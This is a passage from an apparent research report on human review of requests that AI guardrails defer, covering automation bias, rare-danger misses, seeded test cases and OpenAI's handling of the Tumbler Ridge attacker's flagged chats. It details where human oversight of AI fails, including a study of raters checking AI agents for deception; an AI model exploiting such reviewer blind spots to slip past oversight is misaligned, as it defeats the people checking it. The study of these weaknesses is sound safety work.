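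A company's records would not show whether a reviewer deferred to the guardrail or shared its blind spot. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding the guardrail's verdict may prevent deference but won't help a reviewer who shares the blind spot, such as a virologist who has never heard of the technique in question.

Language models give advice in fluent paragraphs, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the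 adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Thirteen Spanish family doctors talked to 260 simulated patients, with or without an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. With the assistant, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first choice matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. That 17-point gap could be due to chance, and one of the three authors is affiliated with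 the assistant's maker.

A reviewer can also keep their own assessment but act on the machine's instead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and then recommended what to do. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed their recommendation to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly. A virologist could similarly recognise an answer as dangerous but release it because 0.3% looks small.

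Automation bias may be harder to find in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. A classifier could barely tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though the notes would also look alike if the doctors and the chatbot usually agreed.

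### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found no average improvement in radiologists' performance from AI predictions. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described an experiment with 227 radiologists in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI alone ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did, but seeing its predictions did not help them on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

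A simple formula shows how much the weight matters. Suppose a reviewer's own reading of a request gives certain odds that it is harmful, and the guardrail's flag should multiply those odds by *K*. If the reviewer gives the flag a weight *w*, the result is

$$\text{final odds} = \text{own odds} \times K^{w}.$$

In the previous section's example, a flag multiplied the odds of danger by 900. A reviewer whose own odds are 1 in 10,000 should put the probability of danger at about 8% after giving the flag full weight (*w* = 1). With half weight the probability is 0.3%, and with none it stays at 0.01%.

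Giving the guardrail's flag full weight is right only if it adds information the reviewer doesn't already have. If the same suspicious phrase triggered the flag and worried the reviewer, giving the flag full weight would count that phrase twice. Reviewers seldom know how much their evidence overlaps with the guardrail's, so even a conscientious reviewer can't be sure how much weight to give the flag.

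The trials with language models also show neglect. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In later trials summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but did not necessarily beat the AI alone. This fits the meta-analysis of human–AI combinations described earlier.

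Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore reduce one error and increase the other.

### What a deferred case tells the reviewer

Most of these experiments gave people advice on every case, but in deferral the reviewer gets only selected cases and can draw conclusions from their selection.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing an AI model's prediction, or being told that it had deferred, changes how people judge. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right for exactly half. Each participant judged 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

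| Share of correct answers | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People were more accurate when they knew the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would improve accuracy only when the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. This model was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred.

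The participants also struggled with the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its predictions, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, no better than guessing. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other data or for experts. The two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects were slightly different for them.

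Rajpurkar's talk also reports that AI advice helped doctors most when the AI was confident and the doctor was not, while uncertain AI advice made doctors perform worse. When a guardrail defers because it is unsure, any advice it gives the reviewer is the uncertain kind that made doctors perform worse.

A guardrail can also defer a request because it rates it as dangerous, and the two reasons for deferring call for different responses. The virology question, with a 0.3% chance of harm, is almost certainly harmless and needs a person only because the possible loss is enormous. A reviewer may block it after seeing only "flagged for biological weapons", or approve it after seeing only "0.3%". Either label suggests an answer before the reviewer has read the question. The note suggested earlier, "no similar request in training data", shows them what to investigate without suggesting an answer.

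Hiding every label would not hide the fact that the case was selected. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their standard when AI gives them a list with more cancers than usual. A notice of deferral may also lose its effect in a queue where 994 of 1,000 cases turn out harmless, whereas Bondi and colleagues' participants saw 80 photographs, about half of which contained an animal.

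### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test of what to show a reviewer. People checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

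Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw web search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant gain.

Showing raters only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not measurably lower it on those the AI had misjudged. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on as many as 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but their accuracy fell significantly on those it had misjudged. Showing raters a pair of opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

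For the virology question, the equivalent would be to show reviewers the relevant textbook page and the user's earlier questions, but not the harm probability. This needn't slow them down. Jain and colleagues' raters with evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, close to the average across all groups. Much of the final accuracy came from using more people. In a follow-up, one rater with evidence was right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and a majority vote of about six was right on 84.5%. Together with the AI, these majorities reached 91.3% on the full set. But six ratings at four minutes each add up to 24 minutes of work per sentence. A company that put six people on every case would need 300 reviewers instead of the 50 in the earlier example.

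The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters working alone scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. Expert reviewers may resemble these practised raters more than the beginners, so a display that helps new staff could make a virologist less accurate.

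Newer results on safety tasks are less favourable to assistance in general. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, groups of three raters corrected 36.7% of the errors made by one AI model. The share fell to 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from that model's assistant. For another model, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with a second method, which split each task into parts and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drops.

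Shi and colleagues tried to prevent deference by listing the candidate answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence, but this wasn't enough. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of values.

On detailed unsafe plans, the groups' miss rate rose from 10.3% without help to 18.8% with the candidate answers and 15.1% with the divided tasks, although their accuracy on safe plans improved. In the earlier cost example, the rise to 18.8% would increase the expected loss from misses on the virology question from $3,090 to $5,640 per review. Such losses can make an assistant not worth buying, even if it makes reviewers faster and more accurate on harmless requests.

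### Judging first, second readers, reasons and training

A reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the guardrail's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. But the order may matter less than it seems. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion, and *AI Consilium* reports that both versions improved on conventional resources. Judging first would also let the company see how often the guardrail's verdict changes a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

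A second look at each case takes more time. If it adds a fifth to a 4.8-minute review, a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time is now busy 96% of the time. By the earlier waiting formula, the average wait for a single reviewer rises from 19 minutes to about 2.3 hours. A quicker version never shows the reviewer the guardrail's verdict. Software compares that verdict with the reviewer's and sends only strong disagreements to another person.

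Adding a second reader may not make review safer. Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The second person had no effect on either kind of error. One explanation, from earlier research on groups, is that people often put in less effort when others share the task. In one experiment Skitka describes, three-person groups made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone.

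Those pairs watched the same screen. Two reviewers who work separately differ from them only if neither sees a verdict that could sway both. In the earlier example, each reviewer missed 10% of harmful requests, but only 1% got past both because their mistakes were unrelated. Now suppose they both see the guardrail's reasoning, and for a fifth of the harmful requests it is convincing enough to mislead anyone. One reviewer then misses 28% and two reviewers miss 20.8%, so doubling the reviewers' time helps little. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

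Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons might make it harder for them to approve a case without reading it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which gives some indirect support. The reasons have to be the reviewer's own, because the machine's can mislead. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate even when they came with visual explanations. If writing takes two minutes, a reviewer gets through about 70 cases a day instead of 100. Agreement becomes the easier choice if a company requires reasons only when someone overrules the guardrail, as many would be tempted to do to save time. Requiring them for every approval above a certain harm probability would avoid this.

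In Skitka's experiment, neither putting the word "Verify" beside each recommendation nor telling students that they must check reduced errors. Training that explained automation bias cut errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on errors of omission. A warning about the bias gives people a reason to doubt an alert in front of them, but doesn't show them where to look when there is no alert.

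Training takes less time than the other remedies. The 20-hour course that the doctors in Pakistan completed would take each reviewer two and a half working days, enough time to review about 250 cases, and they would only need to do it once. Planted errors still lowered those doctors' scores considerably, but the trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the course had made them less vulnerable.

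### Article 14 and Ben Green's criticism

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can override them, interpret their output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

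From 2 December 2027, these duties will apply to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and policing. A chatbot's guardrail against biological weapons is probably not on that list, so Article 14 is probably not binding in the cases discussed here, though it can serve as a model.

Skitka's results suggest that making reviewers aware of automation bias only partly solves the problem, because they could still miss whatever the machine doesn't report. The rule on biometric matches is better founded because it requires separate checks, whereas Skitka's pairs shared a screen.

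Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Part of the evidence comes from Green's earlier experiments with Yiling Chen on lending and pretrial detention. Bondi and colleagues report that people in those experiments failed to account properly for the model's performance, however the researchers presented its predictions.

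Reviewers do sometimes catch the machine's errors. Bondi and colleagues also cite a study of a child abuse hotline (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), where staff changed their decisions in response to a risk score but recognised many of its mistakes. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved on the AI once they received only the right cases and the right information. A defender of Article 14 could add that it requires oversight to be possible but not infallible, and that the Act has separate requirements for accuracy and risk management.

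These replies show that oversight can work in some settings, which Green's proposal allows for. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended, before relying on that oversight. The objection is strongest against a company that releases a riskier model on the grounds that experts review the borderline cases. To meet Green's standard, that company would have to give its own reviewers some wrong guardrail verdicts and count how many they overturn.

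## Why do reviewers miss dangers they seldom see?

Reviewers who can't see the guardrail's verdict still notice that dangerous cases are rare. After a few hundred harmless requests, they expect the next one to be harmless too. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People searched cluttered pictures for tools and could look for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

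### Lower sensitivity or a stricter standard

Reviewers who miss more dangers may have become worse at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, or they may be demanding more evidence before they call a case dangerous. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, and that the reviewer says "danger" when the impression is above some cutoff. Impressions of harmless and dangerous cases form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity:

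$$d' = z(1-\text{miss rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A stricter cutoff causes more misses and fewer false alarms but leaves *d*′ unchanged.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a similar experiment. The last column below is calculated from the paper's average error rates for ten people.

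| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

Misses tripled but sensitivity stayed the same, and later evidence mostly supports this pattern. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards a stricter cutoff, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

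Some of the misses were keypress errors. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer, and this group missed only 10% of the tools even when tools were rarest. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target when they can correct themselves. An undo button would be easy to add to a review screen, but a reviewer who spends almost five minutes on a case probably makes fewer keypress errors than Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who answered in under three seconds on average.

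### Why the stricter standard makes sense

A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should become stricter as dangers become rarer. If a share *p* of cases is dangerous, blocking a harmless case costs *b* and allowing a dangerous one costs *L*, the best rule is to block when

$$\frac{P(\text{impression}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{impression}\mid\text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{b}{L}.$$

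Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 works on the earlier queue, where one case in 11,000 is dangerous. If missing a dangerous request and blocking a harmless one count as equally bad, the reviewer should block only when the evidence favours danger by more than 11,000 to 1, and will miss about 95% of the dangerous requests. If a wrong block costs $100 and a miss costs $10 million, as before, the cutoff falls to 0.11, so the reviewer should block unless the evidence favours harmlessness by at least 9 to 1. The reviewer will then miss about 1% of the dangerous requests and block 22% of the harmless ones.

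With the same skill, a reviewer could miss almost all rare dangers or almost none, depending on whether they aim to make the most correct decisions or to minimize losses.

### Radiologists, screeners and document checkers

The best test on professionals took place in a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

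The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had changed only their cutoff, the clinic rate should have been about 10%, so they may also have been less sensitive there, but fifty healthy cases are too few to be sure. The radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment, although Evans and colleagues argue that they would, if anything, have tried harder with patients who seemed real.

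Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports that specialists who read cervical cancer tests and newly trained airport screeners also tend to miss what they rarely see. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

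Some studies have not found this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large 2003 study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. That study measured how well the radiologists separated sick from healthy patients overall, a measure that a change of cutoff would not affect. Its researchers later reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted.

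Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, whereas a reviewer of AI requests may have to open files and scroll through a conversation. *No stone unturned* (2026) is a little closer to that task, because participants had to turn virtual cubes to find a letter on one side. They missed more letters when letters were rare, although they didn't give up any sooner. If request reviewers behave similarly, a company couldn't detect the problem by checking how long they spend on each case.

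### When people start to see more danger

Rarity can also lead people to over-report what they are looking for. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. In another experiment, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare.

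In the experiment closest to reviewing requests, people accepted or rejected 240 written research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A request reviewer might similarly start blocking ordinary questions about fermentation after months without a real attack.

Feedback explains much of the difference between these results and the prevalence effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment and told only some participants whether each answer was right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people with feedback became less likely to call a given dot blue, while people without it became more likely to. Sensitivity barely changed in either group. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without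 feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms.

The widening does not always occur. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), experts and novices became stricter when they received feedback, but neither group's standard changed significantly without it.

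Request reviewers get little feedback, and most of it comes from harmless users they blocked. This could make reviewers less willing to call a request dangerous, as full feedback does. A company could check which way its reviewers' standards are drifting by having them judge the same borderline cases again several months later.

The same reviewer could have both problems. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory in which people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for stopping the search. A reviewer could block more innocent questions and still stop reading a long conversation before reaching the dangerous message.

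### From 1% to one in 11,000

Filtering should reduce the prevalence effect because it makes harmful requests more common among those reviewed. In the earlier table of 100,000 requests, the guardrail raised their share from 0.02% of all requests to 0.6% of the review queue. That share is within the range of cancer rates in the radiologists' normal and slightly enriched work, where they missed 30% of the added cancers. But the harmless requests left in the queue also look the most like attacks.

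Dangers are about a hundred times rarer in a queue with one in 11,000 than in the hospital study. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Lower rates are very hard to test because a reviewer who judged 100 cases a day would need about 22 years to see 50 dangers at one in 11,000.

Existing results give very different answers when extrapolated to rarer dangers. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in cutoff grew roughly in proportion to the drop in prevalence, measured in percentage points. Going from 1% to one in 11,000 is a drop of less than one point, so on this pattern the cutoff would barely move. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead analyzed millions of searches in an airport-screening game and found that detection depended on the logarithm of how often an item appeared, so each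 tenfold drop in frequency reduces detection by a similar amount. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If the logarithmic pattern continued, reviewers would miss nearly every danger in the sparser queue. But the game's players were not professionals, and they often saw other illegal items even though each rare item seldom appeared. The game is therefore better evidence about rare kinds of danger in a queue where other dangers are common. It suggests that a reviewer who regularly catches fraud could still overlook a request about nerve agents.

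The experiments therefore give good reason to expect more misses when dangers are rare, but they don't show what the miss rate would be when dangers are as rare as one in 11,000. Reviewers who see real attacks so rarely can hardly learn the rate from experience, so their expectations may depend more on what the company tells them. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which small differences in the initial instructions greatly affected searches done without feedback.

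### Seeded cases

A company can make dangers seem more common by adding seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers. Airports in many countries already do this by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with students who looked for a T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the experiment added 50 displays that all contained a T and showed them where it was after they answered. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

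In a later experiment with two possible targets and eye tracking, seeded displays raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked sooner at items that resembled the more frequently seeded target, but they did not inspect more items. In another experiment, every seeded display contained the same target, and people became no better at finding the other one. Seeding a queue with known virology attacks may therefore not help reviewers notice a new kind of attack, which is what a company would most want them to notice.

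Becker and colleagues concluded that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone, so the number of seeded cases matters. Seeding one case per hundred would only recreate the conditions in which Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Seeding more would leave less time for real cases. The table below shows this trade-off for a team that can review a fixed number of cases, using the miss rates from the 2005 experiment.

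| Seeded cases per 100 reviewed | Real cases still reviewed | Miss rate | Real dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 30% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| 50 | 50% | 7% | 47% |

These miss rates come from people looking for tools, so the best number of seeded cases for a real queue could be quite different. The table also assumes that the team drops real cases at random. If the team dropped the least risky ones first, fewer dangerous cases would go unreviewed because of seeding.

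Seeding reviews with test cases does not always work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Bursts, feedback, rewards and rotation

Seeded cases can also come in a short burst. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down, pairing them up and adding more common targets of other kinds. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that a burst did not increase false alarms, but the students they tested almost never mistook an L for a T. Borderline requests are much easier to confuse, so a burst would probably increase false alarms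 there.

Seeing many dangers in a short period can help reviewers spot them afterward, even when dangers become rare again. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched three sets of bags with few banned objects, then one set with many, then a final set with few. They did better on the set with many, and the improvement carried over to the final set. A company could start each shift with ten minutes of known attacks, in place of about two ordinary cases per reviewer.

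Feedback on every case is a worse idea. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards a stricter standard was much larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, because they kept seeing that almost nothing was a target. They also describe an experiment with mammograms, reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), in which researchers exaggerated how many cancers people had missed. This overcorrected, making people too ready to report cancer. A company that did the same would also be lying to its reviewers, who might stop believing its real warnings.

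Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did. Request reviewers could receive a bonus for catching seeded attacks and a penalty for blocking harmless seeded cases, so that nobody could earn the bonus by blocking everything.

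Rotating reviewers between tasks has less direct support. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to moments when their attention had drifted. Changing tasks might bring it back. The order of tasks may matter too, because *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found that the prevalence of disease in one set of skin images affected people's decisions about the next set. After an hour on a queue full of real fraud, a reviewer may be readier to call a biology request dangerous, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest they could still be looking for the wrong signs.

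## What has happened where people already review flagged dangers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments and formulas, but some organisations have had people reviewing flagged dangers for years. At OpenAI, staff read conversations that software has flagged for violence. At companies that make DNA to order, trained staff check suspicious orders. In a large Swedish trial, an AI program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists examined each mammogram. Of these three groups, only the hospitals regularly find out what their reviewers missed.

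### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Those killed were the attacker's mother and stepbrother, five pupils aged 12 or 13, and a teacher at the local school (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that over several days in June 2025, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

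OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation and banned the account, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

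### Where did the process fail?

The software picked out the attacker's first account from those of hundreds of millions of users, and people read the messages. Detection failed later, when the attacker opened another. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

The ban may have made detection harder. It closed the one account that OpenAI had already linked to violent messages, so anything the attacker wrote afterwards looked like it came from a new user. Harrison Dupré describes an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which found that the attacker had discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for months before the shooting. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine does not disclose its sources. If the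 magazine's account is right, reviewers could have learned much more than they knew in June.

It is harder to say whether human judgment failed. The employees who wanted to call the police now look right, but a fair test of their judgment would include every other user who alarmed them and never hurt anyone, and those users don't make the news. Even clinicians do poorly at predicting what an individual will do.

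The referral standard was probably decisive. O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria, so a different rule would have changed the outcome even without better detection or new evidence. But this is a company judging its own case after a massacre, when it is almost impossible to read the messages without being influenced by what happened. Still, the old standard had a clear weakness in requiring danger to be imminent. The attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly when they did not report the future killer.

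Management bears more responsibility for the failure if the rule allowed discretion, because then leaders chose not to act on a warning from their own staff rather than just applying a strict threshold. The disagreement among employees suggests that the criteria left at least some room for interpretation.

In the formulas for learning to defer, the expert's verdict is final, but at OpenAI the employees only advised someone else who made the decision. A company that measures how often its reviewers recognise a threat could therefore still overestimate how often it acts on one.

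Letting any single employee trigger a referral would remove that problem but lead to more mistaken referrals. Suppose each of a dozen employees would wrongly see a credible threat in 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others. At least one of them would see a threat in 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%, of harmless cases. If two specialists with the same error rate assessed each case separately instead, and either could refer it, about 10% of harmless cases would be referred.

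OpenAI might also have had a second chance to catch the case. According to O'Leary, the company had begun working with experts to refine its criteria "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack. The letter doesn't mention rereading cases that reviewers had closed under the old criteria. A company that loosens its standard could apply the new one to its recent bans, starting with those its staff had disagreed about.

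Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so another warning might have changed little. But with a referral, police would have known about both the guns and the violent messages OpenAI knew about.

### OpenAI's revised process

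OpenAI described its current process in April 2026. The trained staff who read a flagged conversation can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for closer review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

OpenAI still uses the words "imminent" and "credible" in its criteria but now interprets them more loosely, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them. Software passes cases to staff who know OpenAI's rules, and those staff get help with difficult cases from mental health and behavioural experts, who know more about violence. The experts can help only if the first reviewer recognises that a case is difficult.

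OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that "a small team" with the authority to ban accounts does that first review of conversations about planned harm to others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. After the attack, O'Leary promised to regularly check the thresholds that trigger a flag. Lowering them would catch more threats but also give the team more conversations to review.

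OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year.

As Rijo points out, OpenAI's post includes neither an earlier total for comparison nor the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria have increased referrals or whether most of the people it reports are dangerous.

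OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and its post links to news reports of two cases. One is a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

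His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers, who are supposed to read the surrounding conversation. A sentence that looks like a plan on its own can turn out to be part of a story when read with the chatbot's previous message.

The case also shows why referrals provide poor feedback. If police intervene and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the user may never have intended one. Appeals against bans can reveal some false alarms. But when reviewers dismiss a flag on a dangerous user, OpenAI may find out only if that user commits a crime and the police or the press publish the person's name.

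More information may come out in court. According to Harrison Dupré, OpenAI faces 37 lawsuits from families affected by the shooting, and another from British Columbia, which alleges that the company could have prevented it. OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo says the company has not committed to reporting particular measures, such as referrals by country.

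### The case against more referrals

It may seem obvious that OpenAI should report anyone who might be planning a massacre. A simple calculation shows how many people that could include. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *L* the harm from the attack, *s* the share of attacks that police prevent after a warning, and *d* the harm from an unnecessary referral. Reporting the user does more good than harm if

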